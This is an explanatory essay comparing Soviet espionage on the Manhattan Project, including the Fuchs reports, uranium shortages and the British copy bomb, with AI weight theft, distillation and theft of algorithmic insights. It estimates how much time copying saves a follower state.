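# Stolen AI model weights and distillation compared with Soviet atomic espionage: how much copying speeds up a rival

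## What a bomb and an AI model require, and what can be copied

Atomic espionage is one state's theft of another's nuclear weapon secrets. The best-known case is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Moscow received a rather detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and copied it, at a time when the Soviet Union did not yet know where it would get its uranium.

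The most capable AI models are newer targets for copying. A handful of companies train them, and the training produces a computer file that an intruder could in principle steal. A competitor can also learn from a model without breaking in, by sending it questions and training another model on the answers. In both cases, the leader is the project at the front and the follower is the project trying to catch up. The follower considered here is an authoritarian state's AI project, and the question is how much time copying would save it.

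### The parts of a first atomic bomb

The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* sorts the industrial work into five groups: mining and refining uranium, separating its isotopes, producing plutonium, designing and building the bomb, and testing it. A project can skip either isotope separation or plutonium production, because an atomic bomb can use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium as its explosive. Both are called fissile materials. When a neutron splits one of their atoms, the split releases energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms. In a large enough mass, this reaction multiplies into an explosion.

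The uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb both start from uranium ore. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own mass) that a uranium bomb needs; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Materials Production in the DOE Complex* (2003) describes the steps that follow. On the uranium route, an enrichment plant concentrates the uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so the plant must separate them by their slight difference in mass. On the plutonium route, a reactor bombards uranium-238 with neutrons and turns some of it into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a separate element, a chemical plant can then dissolve the highly radioactive fuel and extract the plutonium with ordinary, though dangerous, chemistry.

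The choice between uranium and plutonium also affects how hard the weapon is to design. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, breaks the development of the bomb into prerequisites and rates the difficulty of each. A uranium bomb can work like a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another, and Ord counts this among the easier parts. Plutonium from a reactor always contains an impurity that would set off the reaction too early in a gun design. The American designers therefore had to crush the plutonium inwards with shaped explosive charges, a method called implosion, and Ord doubts that they would have managed it in time without three particular experts. The designers tested an implosion device in New Mexico in July 1945 before they trusted the method.

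A spy can copy only the parts of this that can be written down or remembered: designs, physical measurements, and the news of which approaches work. That information can still help a lot. For two years the American programme did not consider a bomb that runs on fast neutrons, until British scientists explained that slow neutrons would produce only a weak explosion. British and German physicists both measured graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a reactor material. The Americans later corrected the British, but Ord writes that the Germans never found the mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce.

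Spies could not carry off ore, reactors or enrichment plants, which took most of the Manhattan Project's money. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion. About 80 percent went to plants for making fissile material, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. These shares probably understate what a design is worth to a follower, because the best scientists were scarce. Scientists cost little to hire, but Ord points out that no government could have found many more of the best ones during the war.

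Besides documents and factories, a bomb project needs tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully write down. Wellerstein notes that physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions and critical mass before Hiroshima, and that the hard parts were chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how. Much of that know-how is tacit, so a rival with stolen papers still has to acquire it by practice.

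### The parts of a frontier AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers that the network learns in training, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build an AI model. They begin by collecting and cleaning data. Pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, teaches the model to predict very large amounts of text and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers shape the model's skills by fine-tuning it on worked examples and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. This stage needs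 less compute (the processing power for training models, running experiments and serving users) but a lot of human labour.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and every query uses compute. Many companies keep their weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send queries to a model the company runs. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

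The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The training run that produces the released model is only one of the expenses. Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, for the research group Epoch AI. Their report, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that all three used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. Before a final run, companies pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that they never release. Much of this spending goes toward finding algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that improve AI systems.

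Data, code, methods and weights are information and can be copied. Chips, data centres and electricity cannot, and the judgement of an experienced research team cannot be copied fully. The bomb also required both information and heavy industry, but its reactors and enrichment plants produced plutonium and enriched uranium, which nobody can copy, whereas training produces a file. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, describes the weights as the culmination of all the costly prerequisites. The only other things it lists as necessary to use them are compute for inference and the model's architecture, meaning the structure that existed before training, which the weights may reveal. In this respect a stolen model is closer to a stolen bomb than to a stolen blueprint, although, unlike a bomb, it needs computing hardware to work, and the thief can run as many copies as that hardware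 will hold.

### Four things a follower can take

A follower can take a finished model, a model's outputs, the methods behind it, or just the knowledge that something works.

Taking the finished model means stealing its weights. Toner (2026) estimates in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model runs to several terabytes, which makes the theft awkward but doesn't prevent it. The thief then has the model's abilities without needing the research team, spending months on the work or paying to train it, and can modify the model freely. But the thief still has no way to make the next model, and a fixed model soon falls behind. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every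 eight months. An important exception is a stolen model that is good enough at AI research, which could help its new owner build a successor. Toner notes that AI companies increasingly use their own models to automate their own work.

A follower who cannot get into the leader's servers can still collect its model's outputs. Distillation here means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) without access to the teacher's weights. Google researchers published a form of distillation in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A rival buys access through the API and collects the model's answers as training data, usually in breach of the terms of service. The most useful outputs may include the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which many companies hide from users.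 Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It lets a developer who already has a training pipeline speed up or skip some phases of training.

The methods are the hardest of the four to describe because an algorithmic insight can be anything from a one-sentence trick to a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. It may sit in a document, a chat message or a researcher's head. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology, which Toner classes as theft of algorithmic secrets. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, weights give the follower an immediate capability, whereas an insight can improve every model it trains afterwards, but only if it has the compute, data and engineers to use the insight. The advantage lasts until the follower would have found the insight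 alone or something better replaces it, which can take weeks or years depending on the insight.

Knowing the methods does not remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though ideas spread easily between laboratories. A follower apparently has to find out for itself what works on its own data and chips.

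The last and smallest item is the knowledge that an atomic bomb is feasible, which Ord calls "a single bit of information" and ranks among the most important secrets of the war. He reasons that a government considering a bomb project did not know whether it would take years or decades, and would lose everything it had spent if it stopped too soon. Proof that the bomb worked removed that fear. In a 1945 statement that appeared in Time's *International Heads Up*, a group calling itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago similarly said that the greatest secret had been that success was possible, and that other countries should now be able to produce bombs in two to five years.

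The leader reveals this kind of knowledge by dropping a bomb or releasing a product, so a rival doesn't need a spy to get it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer.

Atomic espionage gave the Soviet Union methods, so its closest equivalent in AI is the theft of algorithmic insights. The table compares atomic espionage with the three routes for copying AI.

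| Route | What the follower obtains | What the follower must still supply | Does the gain come once or continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic espionage | Bomb designs, measurements, and guidance on which approaches work | Uranium, reactors or enrichment plants, chemical plants, skilled people, a test | Mostly once for each design; the plants that the follower builds go on producing |
| Weight theft | All the abilities of one finished model | Hardware for inference, the architecture if the weights do not reveal it, engineers to run the model | Once, unless the thief steals again or the model helps to build its successor |
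| Distillation | Training data that passes on part of the teacher's abilities | A student model, compute to train and run it, access to the teacher's API | Continues while access lasts, and renews with each better teacher |
| Theft of algorithmic insights | Methods for training or running models more effectively | Compute, data, engineers, experiments to make the methods work locally | Continues across model generations until the methods are obsolete or common knowledge |

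### The question as a counterfactual

To say that copying sped up a follower is to compare two dates, and history supplies only one of them. If the follower reached some capability at time *T*(copy), and would have reached it without copying at time *T*(alone), then the time saved is

*T*(alone) − *T*(copy).

The difficulty is in estimating *T*(alone). The estimate has to account for what the follower's own scientists would have worked out, and for what they could have read in journals or, in AI, downloaded as open-weight models. It also has to account for the knowledge that the technology works, which would have reached the follower anyway. An estimate that credits espionage with all of this will be too high.

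How much time copying saves also depends on what was holding the follower up. Suppose a state needs three years to design a bomb and five to produce the fissile material, and does both at once. A perfect stolen design, delivered on the first day, would save three years of design work, but the bomb would still take five years. If the stolen papers also show how to build a better reactor, they may save a great deal of time. Similarly, how much copying speeds up an AI developer depends on whether it is short of methods, data or compute.

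A follower that installs stolen weights has, for the moment, closed the capability gap, but it may be no closer to training such a model itself. The capability gap is the number of months since the leader first reached the follower's current performance.

All the evidence on *T*(alone) is indirect. Archives and memoirs record what Soviet scientists received and what delayed them, and historians can use these records to infer what would have happened otherwise. Studies of other programmes that copied weapons or industrial technology add cases besides the Soviet bomb. Engineers can estimate how much hardware a stolen model would occupy. Researchers can test distillation experimentally by training a student model with and without a teacher, though usually on a small scale. Companies' reports of distillation campaigns give the number of queries but include much less about what the student gained.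 Benchmark scores measure the gap between leading and following models but cannot separate the effect of copying from that of the follower's own work. The results of theft scenarios depend on the assumptions chosen for them.

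## What espionage saved the Soviet bomb project

Soviet agents obtained their first important document on the atomic bomb in the autumn of 1941, almost a year before the Soviet Union had a project that could use it. The document was the report of the MAUD committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked whether a bomb was possible. In July they had concluded that it was, that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough, and that the work would take two or three years. David Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that John Cairncross, one of the British spies for Moscow known as the Cambridge Five, passed on the report, which arrived there in October.

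Soviet physicists already knew much of the theory. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had been working on chain reactions since 1939. Starting from a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls, whose work also lay behind the British MAUD report, they calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive material, close to the British figure. The German invasion of June 1941 halted Soviet nuclear research before they could publish their result. The MAUD report therefore mainly gave Soviet physicists a second opinion from strong physicists, along with an enrichment method and a schedule. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, read it in late 1942 and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

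### What the spies supplied

Kurchatov assessed each batch of intelligence as it came in. He told the party official Mikhail Pervukhin that espionage had allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book of the same name.

For the first few years the best material came from Britain. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), the historian says that the agency that later became the KGB tried from 1942 to recruit people inside the American project but had almost no success until 1944. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and secret communist, had come over with the British delegation. He worked first on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium by pushing it as a gas through porous barriers, and then moved to Los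 Alamos. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, offered to spy from Los Alamos that autumn. David Greenglass, an army machinist who made models of the explosive lenses for the plutonium bomb, joined them a few weeks later. Other agents worked on the factories, including Russell McNutt, an engineer with the company that designed the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, and George Koval, who worked on radiation safety there and reported to Soviet military intelligence.

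Fuchs's most valuable reports concerned plutonium. An impurity in plutonium rules out a gun-type bomb because its nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, a process called spontaneous fission, and release neutrons of their own. This was entirely new to Soviet scientists because they had no plutonium to measure. In June 1945, Fuchs described the implosion bomb and included a sketch with the important dimensions. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, later told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to be quick.

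Moscow had a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist as sources in the same laboratory, a combination Haynes calls ideal. A single agent may exaggerate or be working for the other side, but Moscow could compare these sources' accounts with one another.

In 2019 Haynes and his fellow historian Harvey Klehr identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, an army technician who arrived in December 1944 and worked on the circuits that fired the bomb's detonators simultaneously. The New York Times then suggested that he probably knew more than the other three and had played a crucial part in the Soviet success. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, went through the laboratory's records and disagreed. Seborer's rank and post gave him access to his own groups' work, but not to plutonium production, metallurgy or most of the weapon physics. No document shows what he handed over. Carr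 ranks him roughly level with Greenglass and far below Fuchs, who attended meetings across the laboratory's divisions and had earlier worked out the theory of the diffusion plant's control system.

### Distrust and re-checking

Moscow was slow to use the intelligence. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the Cambridge agents' information was too good and might be a trap. Carnegie Quarterly quotes a KGB officer who recalled Beria's fear that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future. A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, objects that Beria started the atomic espionage and was the first to alert Stalin to the Western plans, in early 1942. The two accounts are compatible, since Beria could have ordered his agents to collect everything and still doubted what they brought him.

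The size of the project is better evidence of how much the intelligence influenced Soviet leaders. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb's feasibility in September 1942, when the Germans were at Stalingrad. Holloway estimates that the project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and in May of that year Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. Stalin turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. By then Moscow had held good evidence for almost four years that a bomb was possible, but had not paid for the factories needed to build one. The war explains much of the delay, but Hiroshima prompted the crash programme, and Stalin would have learned of the bombing without spies.

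Secrecy inside the project also limited how much the stolen papers helped. Kurchatov could show them to very few people, so he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and his physicists investigated them independently. Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

Even Khariton and his colleagues, who knew the source, had to check everything for themselves because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. They believed a mistake could cost them their lives. Beria was still distrustful just after the 1949 test, when he drove up to a physicist who had watched the American explosions of 1946 and asked whether this one looked the same.

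The checking took an unknown number of months, but it cannot have cancelled the whole benefit of the espionage, because a team that tests a correct answer spends less time on wrong ones. It also left the Soviet Union with people who understood the bomb and could improve it. A team that had only followed a drawing might not have been able to improve the design.

### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

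To make plutonium, Kurchatov needed 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for the first production reactor. He had 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war. Zhores Medvedev gives these figures in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* and describes how slowly the supply grew. The government ordered the country's first uranium mine in November 1942, in the mountains of Tajikistan, where donkeys and camels carried the ore to the processing plant. A donkey could carry 75 to 100 kilograms, and a tonne of concentrate required about 2,000 tonnes of ore. By the end of 1944 the entire Soviet uranium industry had 500 workers.

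Stalin then handed uranium mining to Beria's police, who staffed it with prisoners and deportees. Output rose quickly but from almost nothing. In 1947 the Central Asian mines produced enough concentrate for about 25 tonnes of metal, a sixth of what the production reactor needed.

Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied most of the rest of the uranium. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went to defeated Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Uranium oxide is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so this find held more uranium than the experimental reactor needed. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that the find saved a year on that reactor. American forces had already removed 1,000 tons from the part of Germany that the Soviet Union was about to occupy. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the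 Soviet zone, and these became the early project's main source of uranium.

In 1951, roughly half of the more than 600,000 people in the Soviet bomb project were mining or prospecting for uranium. About 200,000 were mining in Eastern Europe, chiefly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 others worked in construction. The weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium centre together employed about 100,000.

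Kurchatov's team started the experimental reactor in December 1946, almost exactly four years after Enrico Fermi's team had started the first one in Chicago. The production reactor, which prisoners and military construction units built near Kyshtym in the Urals, followed in June 1948. It held about 40,000 small uranium cylinders in 1,124 aluminium tubes that ran through graphite. Water flowed through the tubes to carry off the heat, but the graphite, which slowed the neutrons, had to stay dry. The aluminium corroded under heat and radiation much faster than anyone had expected. Water leaked into the graphite, and the operators had to stop the reactor on 20 January 1949.

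They could have unloaded the reactor safely by dropping the blocks into a pool underneath. But this would have damaged many of the casings, and there was too little fresh uranium for a second load. So Beria, Kurchatov and two other project leaders decided to have the blocks pulled out from above, sorted by hand and reused. Medvedev describes prisoners and staff working in shifts around the clock for 39 days, handling 39,000 intensely radioactive blocks. Kurchatov sorted some of them himself and received a dose that probably shortened his life.

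Holloway said in his interview that the first reactor had to close for a year, but the dates make this unlikely. A year from 20 January 1949 would have ended almost five months after the bomb test, and when the reactor stopped, nobody could tell whether the blocks contained enough plutonium for even one bomb. The 39 days cover only the unloading. Workers then had to dry out the graphite and install new tubes with a protective coating. A stoppage of a few months fits both the repair and the test. Holloway may have been thinking of the whole troubled start-up. Holloway (2004), *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by the industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov, mentions that start-up and similar difficulties at the enrichment plant.

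Even with a working reactor, the Soviets had to wait for usable plutonium. The uranium turns first into neptunium, which decays into plutonium with a half-life of 2.3 days. In the early years, operators stored the uranium blocks for three to seven weeks before sending them to the chemical plant, so that the neptunium could decay and the worst of the radioactivity could die down. Doctors diagnosed radiation sickness in 2,089 workers while the site was establishing plutonium production.

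Enrichment took longer still. Holloway says the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, says the first gaseous diffusion plant began work in November 1949 and could enrich uranium to 75 percent. A separate plant then had to raise it to the 90 percent that weapons required, and Holloway's date may refer to this weapon-grade product. Either way, the uranium came after the first test, even though Fuchs and McNutt had both worked on the American diffusion plant and German specialists were helping with the Soviet one. At least in enrichment, a lack of information does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

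Kurchatov first promised Stalin a bomb for 1947, but Beria later wrote to Stalin that they could not meet that date. The Soviet test on 29 August 1949 alarmed Americans by coming so early, but it was two years behind the Soviet schedule.

| Date | Intelligence and news from abroad | Work in the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | MAUD report reaches Moscow | Nuclear research at a halt since the invasion |
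| Late 1942 | Kurchatov reads the MAUD report | Stalin orders a small research project |
| 1944 to mid-1945 | Reports from Los Alamos on plutonium and implosion | At most about 1,000 people; hardly any uranium |
| August 1945 | Bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Crash programme begins |
| December 1946 | | Experimental reactor starts |
| June 1948 | | Production reactor starts |
| January 1949 | | Corroded tubes stop the production reactor |
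| August 1949 | | First test, with a plutonium bomb |
| November 1949 | | First diffusion plant starts, reaching 75 percent enrichment |
| 1951 | | First highly enriched uranium, by Holloway's account |

### Was the design on the critical path?

A stolen design brings the test forward only if design lies on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines a project's finishing date. For a first plutonium bomb, let *D* be the date when a working design is ready, *F* the date when there is enough plutonium for one bomb, and *A* the time needed to assemble and test it. The test then takes place at

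max(*D*, *F*) + *A*,

where max means the later of the two dates. A stolen design changes *D* and leaves *F* alone, so the time it saves is

max(*D*(alone), *F*) − max(*D*(copy), *F*).

Suppose the plutonium was going to be ready in mid-1949 whatever the designers did. The stolen design saved no time if Khariton's team could have produced its own by mid-1948. It saved one year if the team would have needed until mid-1950, even though the drawings had arrived in 1945.

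The plutonium does appear to have been ready later than the design. The drawings were in Moscow in 1945, and the delays that Holloway describes were in plutonium production and enrichment. Nobody can observe *D*(alone), but the warning about spontaneous fission may have mattered more to it than the drawings. Without that warning, Soviet designers could have planned a gun-type plutonium bomb and discovered the problem only when they had reactor-made plutonium to measure. They would then have had to begin work on implosion while plutonium was already being produced, and the design could easily have been finished after the plutonium was ready. American designers met the same problem in 1944 and, with an extraordinary concentration of talent, needed about a year to reach a test.

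The Soviet delay may well have been shorter than this suggests. Two Soviet physicists, Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940, so their colleagues would have known to look for it in plutonium. The experimental reactor could have given them traces of plutonium to measure well before the production reactor ran. Holloway says that if enriched uranium had been available first, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium weapon, which does not need implosion.

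Intelligence could also have brought *F* forward by telling Kurchatov which kind of reactor to build and which enrichment methods to avoid. By 1945 he had decided to follow the Manhattan Project's route, and he knew that a uranium-graphite reactor would produce plutonium. That choice may have spared the project some expensive mistakes. But such a reactor needed at least about 150 tonnes of uranium, and construction at Kyshtym began long before the project had that much. Uranium was still so scarce in January 1949 that the project's leaders let people receive dangerous doses of radiation to save a single load. The Soviet Union got the extra uranium from German stores and East European mines, which it acquired by winning the war.

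### Estimates of the years saved

The earliest well-known estimate came from Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported that he told an American magazine in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Dean gave no calculation. He said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This suggests that Fuchs gave away a great deal, but it does not show what was holding up the Soviet project, and American officials in 1950 could have known little about its mines and reactors.

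Holloway had far better evidence, from Soviet documents and interviews with participants. Carnegie Quarterly reports from his book that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without intelligence in 1951 or 1952. The first Soviet test was in August 1949, so intelligence would have saved between about a year and a half and a little over three years. The argument is that Soviet physicists had made great progress before the German invasion and later developed hydrogen bombs independently. This is good evidence that they could have built an atomic bomb alone, but weaker evidence of when, and the date remains a historian's informed judgement.

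People who worked on the project praised the intelligence without estimating how many years it saved. Khariton wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs, and he suggested a medal. He and Kurchatov had read the files. Scientists who had not read them believed that they had done the work themselves, and many found it painful to learn otherwise when the history came out around 1990. Testimony from inside the project therefore depends heavily on what the witness was allowed to see. In Holloway's interview, the only figure in years attributed to Kurchatov and Khariton is for the captured uranium oxide.

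Haynes makes a stronger claim than any of these. He argues that the Americans had explored every method of separating uranium and making plutonium, and that the Soviet Union learned which ones failed and so built the bomb at a fraction of the cost, time and manpower. The claim about time is hard to reconcile with the dates. The crash programme took four years from August 1945 to the test, which The New York Review of Books describes as about the same as the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union was much poorer and had just lost some 26 million people, so equal speed may itself be a sign that espionage helped. But the Soviet programme also benefited from knowing that a bomb would work, and from the Smyth Report, the official account of the project that the American government published in 1945.

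Comparing the test with Western forecasts gives a still larger number. The foreword to Shamberg (2001), *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, says that the explosion came at least five years too early for Western comfort and that the Soviet Union had been assumed to be about a decade away. Part of that gap arose because the West underestimated Soviet science and what Stalin was prepared to spend, so it cannot serve as an estimate of what spies contributed.

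The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Why spy?* (2015) that it is very difficult to say how much time or effort the intelligence saved, because the Soviet scientists redid all of the work independently. If they had skipped certain experiments, one could add up how long those experiments had taken in America. But they repeated most of them, so the saving consists of wrong turns they avoided, which left no record. He adds that the Soviet Union had some stolen information on fissile material, the larger part of the job, but had to work out most of that part for itself.

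Wellerstein allows that the secrets may have had value. He says General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would have argued that secrecy bought time, because the industry relied on many inventive tricks that a rival would be slow to reinvent but could learn faster from written information. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of that know-how the spies managed to write down. Their information did not, for instance, prevent the tubes in the Soviet reactor from corroding.

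A saving of one or two years fits what is known about the critical path, especially if the warning about spontaneous fission prevented a false start. A three-year saving would require that espionage also made plutonium available sooner, or that without espionage Soviet designers would have struggled with implosion until 1952. The saving could also have been close to zero if the designers would have solved implosion on their own while they waited for the reactor.

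### The hydrogen bomb design that did not work

Fuchs also supplied a design that was wrong. In April 1946 he attended a conference at Los Alamos on the Super, Edward Teller's plan for a hydrogen bomb, and in 1948 he passed the details to Moscow. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes the Super as a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. A large fission bomb would heat part of the deuterium until its nuclei fused, and the heat from that reaction was supposed to make the rest fuse too.

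Neither step worked. A fission bomb was not hot enough to ignite deuterium. Tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, fuses more easily and could have helped start the reaction, but calculations in 1950 showed that the bomb would need enormous quantities. Each kilogram of tritium made in a reactor means about 70 kilograms less plutonium. Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam then found that even after ignition the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in a secret history in 1952 that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He added that a Soviet programme that relied on Fuchs's information must have failed in the same way.

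Moscow had given the material to Zeldovich's group but withheld it from a second group, which was led by the theorist Igor Tamm and included the young Andrei Sakharov. Kurchatov asked Tamm to check the Zeldovich group's calculations, and Tamm and his students concluded that the design would not work. Sakharov then proposed a different bomb, with alternating layers of fissile material and fusion fuel, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 at 400 kilotons. Re-checking had slowed the fission project, but here it kept the designers from spending more years on a mistake. Fuchs's report did help in one way, by prompting the leadership to set up the two groups.

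The American hydrogen bomb used radiation from a fission bomb to compress its fusion fuel. Ulam and Teller found this method in 1951, after Fuchs had gone to prison, and the first full test followed in November 1952. Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviet Union may have learned the method from the test's fallout, because the mixture of isotopes would have revealed the compression. Bethe agreed with them that Soviet scientists would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build their own bomb.

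Documents that became available later count against this theory. According to Holloway's interview, Soviet officials did not know how powerful the 1952 explosion had been, or even whether it was thermonuclear. Soviet aircraft did collect debris from the 1954 American tests, and analysis confirmed fusion, but scientists did not work out the design from it.

The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. Its fission bomb had come four years after the American one, even with detailed drawings to work from. But by the 1950s the Soviet Union had reactors, trained staff and a reliable supply of uranium, so the shorter delay does not prove that the drawings had been useless. Shortly before the 1955 test, Kurchatov and Khariton signed a letter to the party leadership about the new two-stage principle. They said they did not know whether the Americans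 had also found it, but thought they probably had, given the size of the American explosions.

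## Studies of other copying programmes

Nobody can rerun the Soviet bomb project without the spies, but Britain's project offers a comparison, because it also set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. The British had more than documents to work from, since over 20 of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Yet they took five years, longer than the Manhattan Project itself. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this case in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge, which is also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argue that building a bomb takes skills that no document contains, so each new team has to learn them again.

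### The British bomb

A 1946 American law ended atomic cooperation with Britain, and the British scientists had left their written records at Los Alamos. When Britain began its own project in 1947, those scientists wrote a working manual from memory. Klaus Fuchs remembered the most because he had been reporting the same work to Moscow.

The manual explained the bomb's principle and components well, but was much weaker on how to make the components. None of the veterans knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. The team had to work out for itself how to produce and handle polonium for the initiator, the part that releases a burst of neutrons at the right moment. The explosive lenses, the charges shaped to focus the blast inwards, shrank unevenly in their casts. Nobody found a way to stop this, so the engineers filled the gaps with PVC tape. In 1944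 planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

Some of the delay came from decisions not to copy. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. The British thought it unsafe to take off with a complete weapon and wanted to finish the assembly in flight, but then worried that the plutonium might start a chain reaction while the crew inserted it. The project's leader, William Penney, changed the central part of the design in 1950, and the team changed it again in 1951. MacKenzie and Spinardi also mention causes unrelated to skill: other parts of the British government were slow to release trained staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material.

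The table uses their dates for the first five nuclear powers.

| Country | Start of project | First atomic test | Years taken | Began by copying? | Had people from an earlier design team? | Years from first atomic to first thermonuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
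| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No | 3 |

France had neither the design nor anyone who had worked on it, and took as long as Britain. This does not show that copying was worthless, because France started eight years later and had more published science to draw on, and each country spent a different amount. All five countries also had to produce their own fissile material, which may have determined how long each took, regardless of the design work. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how many months or years the design work takes.

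Pakistan's bomb programme is a cleaner test of how much copying helps. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in a CIA journal, cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, Pakistan had the design and the explosive and lacked only the skill. Dennis thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme, and a source quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi says the Pakistanis needed several years to master implosion even with a proven design. This is the most direct estimate of the delay caused by missing skill, but it rests on press reports and on what American officials said about a secret programme.

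### How far the tacit knowledge argument holds

MacKenzie and Spinardi's other main evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American. By the late 1980s these designers had some of the fastest computers in the world and simulation programs of up to a million lines. The programs still left out important physics, and designers were pleased if an explosion came within 25 percent of the prediction. They used their judgement to decide which parts of a program to trust. A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

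The designers had a motive to say this, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban would be easier to accept if computers could replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that staff who favoured a ban and computer specialists, who had reason to praise their programs, did not deny the role of judgement either. That is a fair answer, but the interviewees had mostly worked on compact modern warheads, in which a small error can spoil the explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a large, crude bomb is more forgiving.

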